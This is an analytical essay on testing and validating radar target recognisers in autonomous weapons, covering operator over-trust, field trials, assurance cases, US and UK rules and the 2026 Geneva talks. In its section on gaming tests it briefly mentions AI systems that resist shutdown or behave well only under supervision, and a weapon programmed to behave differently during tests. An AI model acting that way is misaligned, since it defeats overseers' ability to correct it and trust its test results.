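The rule for when the weapon attacks an object it has labeled as a target needs to be tested separately from recognition. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise to break off or ask the operator. Recognition error rates don't show whether the weapon will do this. The trials should include several objects in view, no objects in view, and a target that drives out of the permitted area. They should also show what the weapon does after it rejects an object, because it could make a mistake if it circles back for another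 look.

### Operators who trust the software too much

People still decide where and when to activate an autonomous weapon, and some designs let a supervisor stop an attack. These people may accept the machine's answer without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that the operators' training had focused on generic threats and had not taught them to identify false alarms.

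More people may soon supervise in this way. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. In the doctrine, the Pentagon envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human always remains in the loop for critical decisions.

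A tester can measure over-trust by showing people the same images with and without the recogniser's answer. Suppose that analysts call 3% of civilian vehicles targets when working alone, but 30% when the software has already labelled the vehicles as targets. If the recogniser mislabels 1% of civilian vehicles, a supervisor who performed like these analysts would stop 70% of the resulting attacks, and the weapon would attack 0.3% of civilian vehicles. A buyer who assumed that the supervisor would judge each image independently would expect 0.03%, a tenth of that rate.

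The tester has to plant wrong labels because a good recogniser makes too few mistakes to study. At a 1% error rate, a session with 200 civilian vehicles produces about two. Planting many more would make the participants suspicious and more careful than they would be at the end of a quiet night shift. The trial therefore needs long sessions with few errors, which makes it expensive.

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches the system's actual reliability, as something to test during development. It also says testers should evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including outside the conditions it was designed for. Commanders need this understanding as well as supervisors, because a commander who has heard only that the recogniser "passed at 1%" may send the weapon into snow without knowing whether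 it was designed for those conditions.

### Field trials in stages

Field trials add the missing parts a few at a time, so that when something fails, the tester has some idea why. The order varies between programmes, but a cautious programme might use the following one.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | the onboard computer, fed with recorded images | slow or altered answers |
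| Captive flight | sensor, computer and tracker, carried by an aircraft over real vehicles | errors from vibration, motion and poor cropping |
| User trial | the same equipment, with soldiers in an exercise | confusing displays, over-trust, uses that nobody planned |
| Unarmed flight | the weapon steering itself, without a warhead | a bad choice among several objects, failure to break off |
| Live fire | the whole weapon, on a closed range | faults in the last seconds before impact |

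The US Army's work on aided target recognition shows part of this sequence. The software helps soldiers identify targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon. ExecutiveGov reports that the Army centre developing it adapted it for drone missions using comments from the operational unit that tried it. The centre is now combining it with software that coordinates several drones, to test how well recognition works across a group. As of October 2026, a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona was planned to follow.

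Soldiers' comments are good evidence about whether people can and want to use the software, but poor evidence about its error rates, because a soldier in an exercise often can't tell which vehicles the software missed. ExecutiveGov gives no error rates from the trial. Any images the developers used to adapt the software are now development data, so the Yuma test will be most informative if it uses vehicles that the unit didn't use. The test can't fill the cells for snow or dense woodland, because Yuma is in a desert.

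Captive flights are probably the best value for a tester worried about false alarms. The weapon can't release anything, so the aircraft can pass over hundreds of civilian vehicles while the tester records what the weapon would have attacked. If the tester chooses the vehicles independently, each one counts towards the 299. Live shots are too few for this purpose. Ten successes in ten shots show with 95% confidence only that the weapon succeeds more than 74% of the time. Live shots are still worth paying for, because a fault in the last seconds of flight may not appear in any earlier trial.

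Some situations are too dangerous to stage, such as a bus full of people driving between the weapon and its target. The manual recommends linking a live system to a simulation for cases like this. The tester could fly the real drone over an empty range and insert a simulated bus into its sensor feed. That would test whether the weapon breaks off its attack once it has recognised a bus, but not how often it recognises real buses.

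### Putting the evidence into an assurance case

Testing may produce thousands of pages of results, more than the officials who decide on fielding will read. An assurance case organizes the evidence into an argument that these officials can check. It starts from one main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. A Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems (2025) recommends using assurance cases.

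*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for components that learn from data. Its examples are self-driving cars and cancer screening, but the method also suits a recogniser well. Each stage ends with a written piece of the argument. The right-hand column below applies the stages to the running example.

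| AMLAS stage | Content for the radar recogniser |
|---|---|
| Scoping | how a recognition error could lead to an attack on civilians, and what else might prevent it |
| Safety requirements | at most 1% of civilian vehicles called targets, within the stated conditions |
| Data management | accreditation of the simulator; vehicles and sites reserved for testing |
| Model learning | the frozen networks and a record of the settings that the developer tried |
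| Model verification | the sequestered measured test, the test matrix and the red team's results |
| Deployment | results from the onboard computer, field trials and trials with operators |

The stages don't run strictly in order. If a field trial shows that the detector crops images badly, the developer may have to return to the training data and repeat every later stage.

One claim in the case might be that in dry, open country, with the radar looking down at 15°, the recogniser classifies fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles as targets. The evidence is a test on 299 civilian vehicles recorded after the freeze, in which the onboard version classified none of them as a target in any image. This supports the claim with 95% confidence, assuming the 299 are a fair sample of the civilian vehicles where the weapon will be used. A reviewer should question that assumption first, for example by asking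 how many of the vehicles came from one depot.

A second claim might be that the recogniser's error rate also stays within 1% beside trees. The 120 measured images taken there are too few to support this, even if the recogniser made no errors on them. The claim therefore has to be replaced by a limit on use that allows the weapon to search only open ground.

Such a limit needs its own evidence. Somebody must turn an instruction to avoid trees into boundaries on a map, with a margin for errors in the map and in the weapon's position. The case then needs a new claim, testable in field trials, that the weapon stays inside those boundaries and breaks off if an opponent jams its satellite navigation.

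Civilian traffic may require another limit, because a larger share of target declarations is wrong when there are more civilian vehicles per target. A commander rarely knows how many launchers are hidden in an area, so a workable limit would have to be based on the amount of civilian traffic, which recent surveillance can measure.

AMLAS covers only the learned component, and Hawkins and colleagues write that it should be used together with wider safety standards. It assumes that the safety requirement set for the component is correct. A flawless AMLAS case could therefore show that the recogniser meets the 1% limit without giving any reason to think that 1% is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking the acceptable risk from an existing system, from standards, or from people who understand the setting. For a weapon, this leaves much to the defence ministry's judgement.

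Writing an assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. An official review later found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. The people who write a case usually want the system approved, so it is sensible to pay a separate reviewer to look for reasons each claim might be false, and to print those reasons beside the claim.

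### What the rules require before fielding

Four sets of rules are relevant to the decision. Two are the American directive and manual already mentioned. The third is the British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. The fourth is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons.

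| Rule | Whom it binds | Who decides | Measured data and simulation | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | the Pentagon and the US armed forces | three senior officials | realistic tests; simulation where feasible when re-testing software | the deputy defence secretary, for the senior reviews |
| Manual 5000.101 | the same bodies, when they test AI-enabled systems | test agencies judge performance; others decide on fielding | the independent test set may be real, synthetic or both | the director of operational testing, for programmes on that office's oversight list |
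| JSP 936 | Ministry of Defence staff | each defence organisation assigns responsibility | lists a separate simulation policy, JSP 939 | the cover note names nobody, but allows for late compliance |
| Article 36 | states that have joined the protocol, including the UK but not the US | each state for itself | not mentioned | nobody |

Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group, such as one formation of tanks. A model of tank does not count as a specific group, so the weapon in the running example, which is sent to find any launcher of a given type, is autonomous. It needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The second approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised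 ones that defend bases and crewed vehicles by intercepting incoming attacks.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. CNAS (2023) noted that the previous version used the stricter word "ensure". The directive's glossary says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. A buyer who wants a 1% error limit must therefore write it into the requirement.

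In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary may waive the two senior reviews and their associated checks. The directive does not extend this waiver to its separate section on testing or to the duty to hold legal reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make the reviews transparent, and noted that the directive does not cover the CIA.

The manual requires testers to withhold an independent test set from the developers, and the set must have no "common instance" with the earlier data. Read literally, this is a weak safeguard for radar images, because two views of the same lorry a degree apart are different instances. The set must also represent operational conditions, but the manual gives no minimum share of measured data. It describes simulation as complementing live data, and requires accreditation and a clear account of which test data are real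 and which are synthetic. A purely synthetic test set would go against the spirit of those provisions, but the passage on test sets seems to permit one. The buyer can rule this out by stating in the contract how many real vehicles the test must include.

JSP 936 distinguishes between "must", which is compulsory, and "should", which is good practice. The cover note softens this by describing the document as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that can't yet comply are to understand the risk and plan how they will do so. The ministry judges compliance by how a team builds and uses a system, so it doesn't keep a list of acceptable systems. It intends to review the policy at least every two years, which made the first review due by November 2026. Burges Salmon, a law firm, reports that the ministry's AI centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, which treats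 risk management as continuous throughout a system's life.

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state reviews its own weapon and need not publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the directive requires a legal review of new weapons and of modifications to existing ones.

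A lawyer reviewing the weapon needs more than an overall accuracy figure such as 95%. One long-standing rule prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. To apply it, the lawyer needs to know which civilian vehicles the recogniser mistakes for targets, how often, and in what surroundings. The lawyer may find the weapon lawful over an empty training area but unlawful beside a busy road. The lawyer should therefore see the limits in the assurance case before the review ends, and any conditions the lawyer sets should be added to the case. The existing duty to review new weapons doesn't depend on the talks between states in Geneva about further rules for autonomous weapons.

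### Changes in Washington up to December 2026

On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the American Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September), followed by annual reviews. No new version seems to have been reported by early December, though one may exist. Testers should check which version applies before planning a trial.

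In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's office of operational testing cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The office is still responsible for approving exceptions under the manual, but it has fewer people to examine the requests.

New bodies are taking on some of the testing. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a joint task force as the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee's defence bill would give a new robotics command its own authority over operational tests. Testers who work closely with the units will quickly learn what breaks, but an organisation responsible for deploying weapons has a reason to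 pass those weapons.

The project's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They gave no date for operational testing to begin. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the project's leaders had issued further guidance with deadlines for the new command. Combat is a poor way to measure false alarms, because often nobody can inspect the wreckage, and by then the people a test was meant to protect may be dead, although it does provide real sensors, opponents and weather.

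### Which changes reopen the decision

An approval covers the weapon that was tested, in the conditions the evidence covers. Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so the programme should settle in advance which changes count. The manual requires the programme to write down what will trigger new tests after fielding. For the running example, the list might read as follows.

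| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | the measured test, the test matrix and the red team's attacks |
| Lower threshold for rejection or attack | the measured test at the new setting |
| New antenna, resolution or image processing | the measured test, with images from the changed sensor |
| Changed simulator | accreditation; the measured test if the developer retrains on its images |
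| New theatre | measured tests on local civilian vehicles and ground; the legal review |
| New decoy or camouflage | the red team's attacks, then any tests that a remedy requires |

Changing the simulator does not alter a recogniser already in service. But if engineers discover that an old version of the simulator calculated some reflections wrongly, any claim in the assurance case that relied on images from that version has to be reopened.

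A new theatre is the easiest change to overlook, because the software has not changed. The lorries there may be of different makes and carry different loads, and there may be more of them for each target. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an American memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. It also sets a target of ten days for legal reviews, counted from when the reviewers have the information they need. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that Hegseth reissued the guidance in November. Avoiding duplicate reviews is sensible when the conditions are the same, but if a similar rule applied to the radar weapon, somebody would have to recognise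 that a move from desert to farmland was a material change.

Frequent updates cause the hardest problem. The directive requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which is useful when an opponent changes its camouflage. But testing a recogniser against the 1% limit after monthly retraining would require 299 new civilian vehicles each time, or nearly 3,600 a year, for just one condition. The directive suggests re-testing software in simulation whenever feasible. For this recogniser, a simulated test would catch an update that caused a serious failure, such as no longer recognising bulldozers. It could easily miss a rise in false alarms from 0.5% to 2% on real lorries, because the simulator may lack the detail that causes them.

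One compromise is to keep a set of measured images secret, run every update on it, and tell the developers only whether the update passed. The evidence weakens each time testers reuse the set, so the programme would still need to test on new vehicles at fixed intervals and after any large change. Between those tests, the assurance case should state that the newest version has weaker evidence behind it than the version first approved.

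### What to record in use

Each weapon should send back its software version, sensor settings and position, the images behind every target declaration, and the score it gave each object. It has to transmit this data before impact, because the explosion may destroy the computer. A random sample of the objects it did not attack is just as important, because people who examine only the vehicles it hit cannot find out how many launchers it passed over.

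Some warning signs are visible without inspection on the ground. If the recogniser rejected 8% of civilian vehicles in the tests but rejects 30% of the first 200 objects in a new area, something has changed, even if nobody yet knows what those objects were. This is an example of data drift, a gradual or sudden change in what the sensor delivers. The manual requires testers to support timely detection of drift, along with ways to alert the operator, disengage the weapon or return to an earlier version.

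Before the first mission, the programme should also write down how many confirmed errors will suspend the approval, because a limit set in advance is easier to act on. Suppose investigators can establish what happened with 50 civilian vehicles that the weapon examined, and three of them were false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were 1%, three or more would occur only about 1.4% of the time, so this result is a strong reason to stop and investigate.

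It is unclear how many programmes plan to collect such records. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, with tasks that included identifying targets automatically. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff its guidelines on responsible AI was authorised to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

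## Whether validation standards should be mandatory

Defence ministries write most of the rules for fielding autonomous weapons themselves, and they can change or waive them. Many governments therefore want binding international rules on these weapons, and some researchers want shared standards for testing them. People often treat these demands as one, although a state could accept either without the other.

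### The case and its four premises

The case for mandatory validation rests on four claims. Faults that a recogniser learns from synthetic data can stay hidden until someone tests it on measured data. Developers and armies in a hurry have reason to skip that test, and outsiders can't find out whether they did. States could agree on a minimum test without revealing the signatures they keep secret. If these claims are true, voluntary testing will let some weapons reach the field with errors that nobody has looked for, and a shared rule could prevent that with little risk to anyone's security.

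There is good evidence that faults can stay hidden during training. In 2022 Camus and colleagues trained networks on 3D models from the internet. Training ran smoothly, but the networks failed on most measured images. Faults can also stay hidden when networks are trained on measured data, for example when a network learns to recognise the patch of grass under a vehicle rather than the vehicle itself. A compulsory test should therefore cover every learned recogniser, however its developers trained it.

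A ministry might fairly say that it can't measure the detection rate for an opponent's launchers if nobody has recorded them. But this scarcity, which drives developers to simulation, is a poor excuse for not measuring false alarms, which can kill civilians. The false alarm rate depends on civilian vehicles. An army can usually hire those, and ATRNet-STAR shows that recording many types is practical.

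The premise about incentives is only half right, because armies have more reason to measure some errors than others. Missed targets put an army's own troops at risk, while the worst effects of false alarms fall on people in another country. Without mandatory standards, programmes will probably test detection more thoroughly than false alarms. They are also under pressure to move quickly. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a March 2026 briefing on a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute about how states are changing their procurement to adopt military AI faster. None of this proves that any army skipped a measured test, and armies publish so little that proof either way would be hard to find.

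That secrecy is the third premise, and it holds for the public and foreign governments, as the Swedish and Russian drones illustrate. It holds less well for a state's own auditors, who can question officials and may have the clearance to read test reports. The premise also weakens the conclusion, because outsiders who can't find out whether an army tested its recogniser can't check its compliance with a testing rule.

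Publishing a test method would reveal few secrets. An opponent learns nothing about what a launcher looks like on radar from a rule that testers must record 299 independently chosen civilian vehicles. Results are more sensitive, since an opponent who learned that the recogniser fails beside trees could park launchers there. A state could publish the method and whether the system passed, and show the full results only to cleared reviewers, but the public would then have to trust the reviewers.

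### A proposal for a voluntary standards body

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), of Harvard University and the US Army War College, argue for international validation standards in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. Their proposal covers any military system that needs machine learning to function and contributes to decisions on lethal force with some degree of autonomy, whether or not people supervise it. This includes software that only advises a commander, and it applies regardless of what data the system was trained on.

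Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry about models that do well only in the conditions where someone has checked them. A weapon might train on images from many climates, but if engineers tune and validate it only in temperate Europe, it may do badly in the tropics. The standards would therefore include benchmarks of behaviour, thresholds for performance when the context changes, and records of failures that appear only after deployment. They would put real-world performance ahead of interpretability, meaning how well people can follow a model's reasoning, because researchers have no settled way to measure interpretability in complex models.

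The paper proposes voluntary validation standards. Members of a consortium, a "standing international forum—not a fixed treaty", would write and revise them, and each government would test its own weapons with its own staff. The proposal is modelled on internet protocols and the auditing of financial risk. The paper argues that treaties change too slowly for the technology. It also calls for binding prohibitions on AI in nuclear launch decisions, so the choice to make validation standards voluntary was evidently deliberate.

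Under the proposal, governments would do the testing themselves, yet the consortium could "coordinate audits" and "verify compliance". Simmons-Edler and colleagues don't explain how the consortium would verify a test it didn't run on a weapon it may not be allowed to examine. They also warn that states can easily circumvent oversight when there are no shared standards, but a state can avoid a voluntary standard by not adopting it.

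Even if validation standards were not mandatory, a voluntary body could define what counts as an adequate test. At present, a minister or auditor who asks whether a recogniser has passed "validation" may truthfully be told that it has, when the validation used simulated images.

### What would make a standard binding

| Route | Who must comply | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
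| Procurement contract | the supplier | the buyer, by refusing delivery or payment | the buyer can waive it |
| National law | the ministry and its suppliers | courts, legislators and auditors | it covers only one state, and secrecy hampers the courts |
| Treaty | the states that join | the other members, if they agree on inspections | states can stay out, and cheating is hard to detect |

Contracts are the quickest way to make validation standards mandatory. A voluntary standard binds a supplier as soon as a contract cites it, so the consortium's work could become binding without a treaty. If several allies put the same clause in their contracts, a supplier would have to meet it to sell to all of them. But a contract protects only what the buyer cares about, and a buyer in a hurry can drop the clause.

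Directive 3000.09 and the British rules are internal policies, which ministries can change on their own. A statute would take that power away from them. Legislators could also require an annual count of the weapons fielded without a test that measured false alarms. The count would not reveal target signatures, and ministers would be expected to explain it.

A treaty would place additional duties on other states. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires the protocol's parties to review new weapons, but it does not specify how much testing a review needs. A new agreement could specify this, but governments have been discussing whether to have one for more than a decade.

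### The Geneva talks

The discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, this 1980 treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and the dispute is over whether to add one on autonomous weapons. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

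From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) drafted elements of a possible instrument. A late draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers testing in one clause. States "should" make sure that people understand weapons' capabilities and limits through testing and evaluation, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". Another clause concerns bias, including bias in data sets, and is the draft's closest reference to training data. The draft sets no error limit and does not require measured data, so a state that ran only simulated tests could argue that it had followed the draft's recommendation.

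The wording kept changing until the last evening. A later draft dropped the word "realistic" before "simulations", and Australia asked the group to restore it, according to a United Nations transcript. On 3 September 2026 the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented another revision. In the automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that the text now required only that people be able to understand the weapon, because understanding itself is difficult to ensure. Armenia's delegate welcomed that draft's safeguards on reliability.

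The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on the night of 4 to 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text no longer referred to reliability, predictability, explainability, traceability, design or development. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States, which had insisted on changes. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records in den Bosch's presentation of the adopted text to a preparatory meeting. He listed measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and the requirement that people be able to understand its effects, but didn't mention testing.

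These deletions matter to testers because an error rate measures reliability, and developers choose the simulator and the training images during design and development. The text is also non-binding, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* (The Straits Times).

The parties then met for the review conference they hold every five years. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have.

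The parties settled on "develop" because some delegations wouldn't accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States had asked for five years, according to a German report reposted in Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. Even so, the talks seem unlikely to produce a binding testing requirement before late 2028.

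### Existing law, secrecy and speed

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It said it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules. This position has some merit, because attackers already have to distinguish civilian objects from military ones and take precautions, whatever weapon they use.

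However, the law doesn't specify how many lorries a tester must record. One state could approve a weapon after measuring 299 vehicles and another after an afternoon of simulation, and both could claim to have complied. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A precise national rule would close this gap for one state's weapons as well as a treaty would, so this argument supports a technical standard more strongly than a new treaty.

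Just before the experts adopted their report, Türkiye's delegate said that nobody should read the text as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data sets, according to the United Nations transcript. A measured test doesn't require states to share any of these. The tester needs the frozen recogniser, the weapon's sensor and some vehicles. Since all of them can stay inside the country, secrecy is a much better argument against foreign inspectors than against the test.

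The need for speed in wartime is a harder objection, because delays also cause deaths. An army under attack may reasonably prefer a weapon with an uncertain error rate now to a proven one next year. How long a test takes depends on what it covers. If an aircraft can record 30 newly chosen civilian vehicles a day, 299 vehicles take ten flying days. Tests in snow may have to wait until winter. A sensible rule would therefore let an army field the weapon in the conditions already tested and add others as it tests them. The rule would also make any emergency waiver expire on a fixed date.

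Armies could also prepare in peacetime by recording civilian vehicles with the sensors they expect to use and withholding the images from developers. Without such preparation, they may be tempted to test the weapons in combat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues even fear that policymakers may seek a conflict to learn how well their weapons work.

### Tests that developers can game

In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) argue that the Geneva drafts placed too much confidence in testing. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target, and add that nobody can measure a risk they haven't thought of.

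Several of the dangers the paper lists, such as a system that resists being switched off or behaves well only under supervision, concern software that pursues goals or keeps learning in use. They are much less relevant to a frozen network that sorts radar images into classes, and the paper illustrates them with invented scenarios, not experiments. Goodhart's law does apply to the people who build that network. Developers have chosen settings by their MSTAR scores for years, and they would tune their networks to a compulsory test in the same way if it used a fixed set of images.

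A standard can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by fixing how testers choose vehicles while requiring new vehicles for each test. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A supplier could similarly program a weapon to behave differently during tests, so testers should include some trials that don't look like tests.

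Colijn and Podar would regulate the classification algorithm instead of the outcomes a weapon produces, whereas Simmons-Edler and colleagues want performance to come first. For a recogniser, performance seems the better basis for regulation, because a regulator who read the network's millions of weights would still not know how often it mistakes a lorry for a launcher. Colijn and Podar are right that a test score covers only the conditions the testers thought to try, which is a reason to mark performance in all other conditions as unknown.

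In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the Geneva experts, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots raised a related concern, that realistic simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. A frozen recogniser is usually deterministic, in that it gives the same answer whenever it sees the same image. Simulated tests of it can still mislead, as Salsa's did, because the simulated images are wrong. The campaigners' caution is therefore justified, and it applies to deterministic systems too.

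### Compliance that nobody can verify

The most serious objection to a treaty on validation is that inspectors can count missiles but can't see from the outside which recogniser a missile carries. A state could test one version and load another in an afternoon. The proposals above don't solve this problem.

Partial remedies exist. A state could deposit a digital fingerprint of each recogniser it approves. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters the weights but does not reveal how the network works. If investigators later recovered a readable copy from wreckage, as they apparently did in Zaporizhzhia, they could check whether the state had approved that version. Allies could go further by bringing their own lorries to a test and watching which ones the weapon would have attacked, without seeing the images or the code.

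Neither remedy would catch a government determined to cheat, and by the time the fingerprint helps, people may already have died. Rivals therefore don't yet seem able to verify each other's compliance. Verification is much less of a problem for a national rule, because national auditors can examine the weapon, the images and the contract. A state would still worry that its rivals are skipping the tests, but it loses less by testing than it may fear, because a weapon that attacks lorries instead of launchers is also less effective militarily.

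### Whether a certificate would make the weapons respectable

Some opponents of autonomous weapons have the opposite worry, that standards would help these weapons spread. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) criticised voluntary measures because they would "pave the way" for widespread development and use. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit weapons that people can't meaningfully control.

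The worry about mandatory standards is reasonable, because a supplier will put its certificate in its brochure and readers may take "passed" to mean that the weapon is acceptable anywhere. Scaleout already calls its drone system validated, although it has not published an error rate. Testing also can't resolve whether a machine should choose whom to kill.

Campaigners don't object to testing itself. Stop Killer Robots asked the Geneva experts to keep the clause on understanding a weapon's effects and to turn that part of the draft into legal rules. Testing could also help a prohibition work, because the December 2025 draft bars states from using a weapon whose effects they can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. For example, a state that has never tested its recogniser in snow has little basis for claiming to anticipate what the weapon will do in those conditions.

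Two provisions would partly address the campaigners' worry. The certificate could state that it grants no permission to use the weapon and lapses outside the tested conditions. The standard could also exclude weapons that target people. A tester can label a lorry as civilian or military and count the system's errors, even if the radar cannot distinguish the two. But a soldier who is trying to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one who is about to fire, and a test built on labelled vehicles does not measure whether the system can distinguish them. Even with both provisions, governments might adopt the standard and then stop discussing prohibitions, as the campaigners fear.

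### How civil aviation and road transport do it

An airliner can't carry passengers until an aviation authority has approved its design. For failures that would destroy the aircraft, the usual target is less than one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure (three divided by the limit, as for false alarms). No manufacturer can test for that long, so authorities also examine how engineers designed and checked the system. This is harder with a neural network, because nobody wrote its rules. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asked applicants to define the operating conditions and keep test data independent of training data. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval.

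The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems requires an authority to approve a fully automated vehicle type before sale. A manufacturer that relies on simulation also has to show that the simulator is credible for that purpose, a requirement that closely resembles accreditation. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, but the regulator can buy a car, test it and order a recall. Since 2021 the regulator has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

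The voluntary consortium would resemble the American system for cars, but without a regulator. Self-certification works tolerably for cars partly because anyone can buy a car and test it. With weapons, the state that would regulate them is also the customer, and the people harmed by a mistake can seldom sue that state or vote in its elections. Civilian rules also don't have to account for an enemy who builds decoys. The European Union's AI Act, which sets compulsory requirements for high-risk civilian systems, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

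A defence ministry could still adopt the separation between the people who approve a system and the people who need it delivered. The duty to report failures would also carry over, though a weapon's worst failures may happen where nobody can investigate them.

### What a minimum standard could contain

The items below come from the tests in earlier sections. Each is there because it would catch a failure that the others could miss.

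| Requirement | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Written operating conditions, with untested ones marked unknown | a weapon tested on dry grass goes into snow |
| Measured images of independently chosen civilian vehicles, recorded after the freeze | simulated tests hide false alarms, or developers tune to the test images |
| The weapon's own sensor and computer in the final test | the network gives different answers once engineers shrink it |
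| Separate results for ambulances, fuel tankers and similar types | a good average hides one dangerous confusion |
| Objects from outside the training classes | the recogniser calls a combine harvester a launcher |
| Whole passes over vehicles, scored by the weapon's final decision | errors persist from image to image, or a label jumps between vehicles |
| A red team with the complete recogniser and a fixed time limit | a cheap decoy draws an attack beside houses |
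| A log of every attempt at the test, including failures | a supplier keeps trying until it passes by luck |
| A list of changes that require a new test | an update raises the false alarm rate unnoticed |
| Records from use, open to an independent investigator | performance drifts in a new area |

The table contains no error limit. States would struggle to agree on one, and a lax common figure could become the rate that every buyer asks for. The standard could instead fix the confidence level at 95% and require each state to record its own error limit before the test. Legislators could then ask why their ministry accepted a 5% limit when an ally demanded 1%.

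Whether armies follow such a standard will depend on cost. The 299 civilian vehicles needed for a 1% limit can be reused for tests on grass, in snow and beside trees, provided the developers never see the images. Requiring 299 of every civilian type as well would probably be too much. An army that can find only 29 different ambulances can show at best that the rate for ambulances is below 10%. It should report that weaker figure and keep the weapon away from places where ambulances are likely to be.
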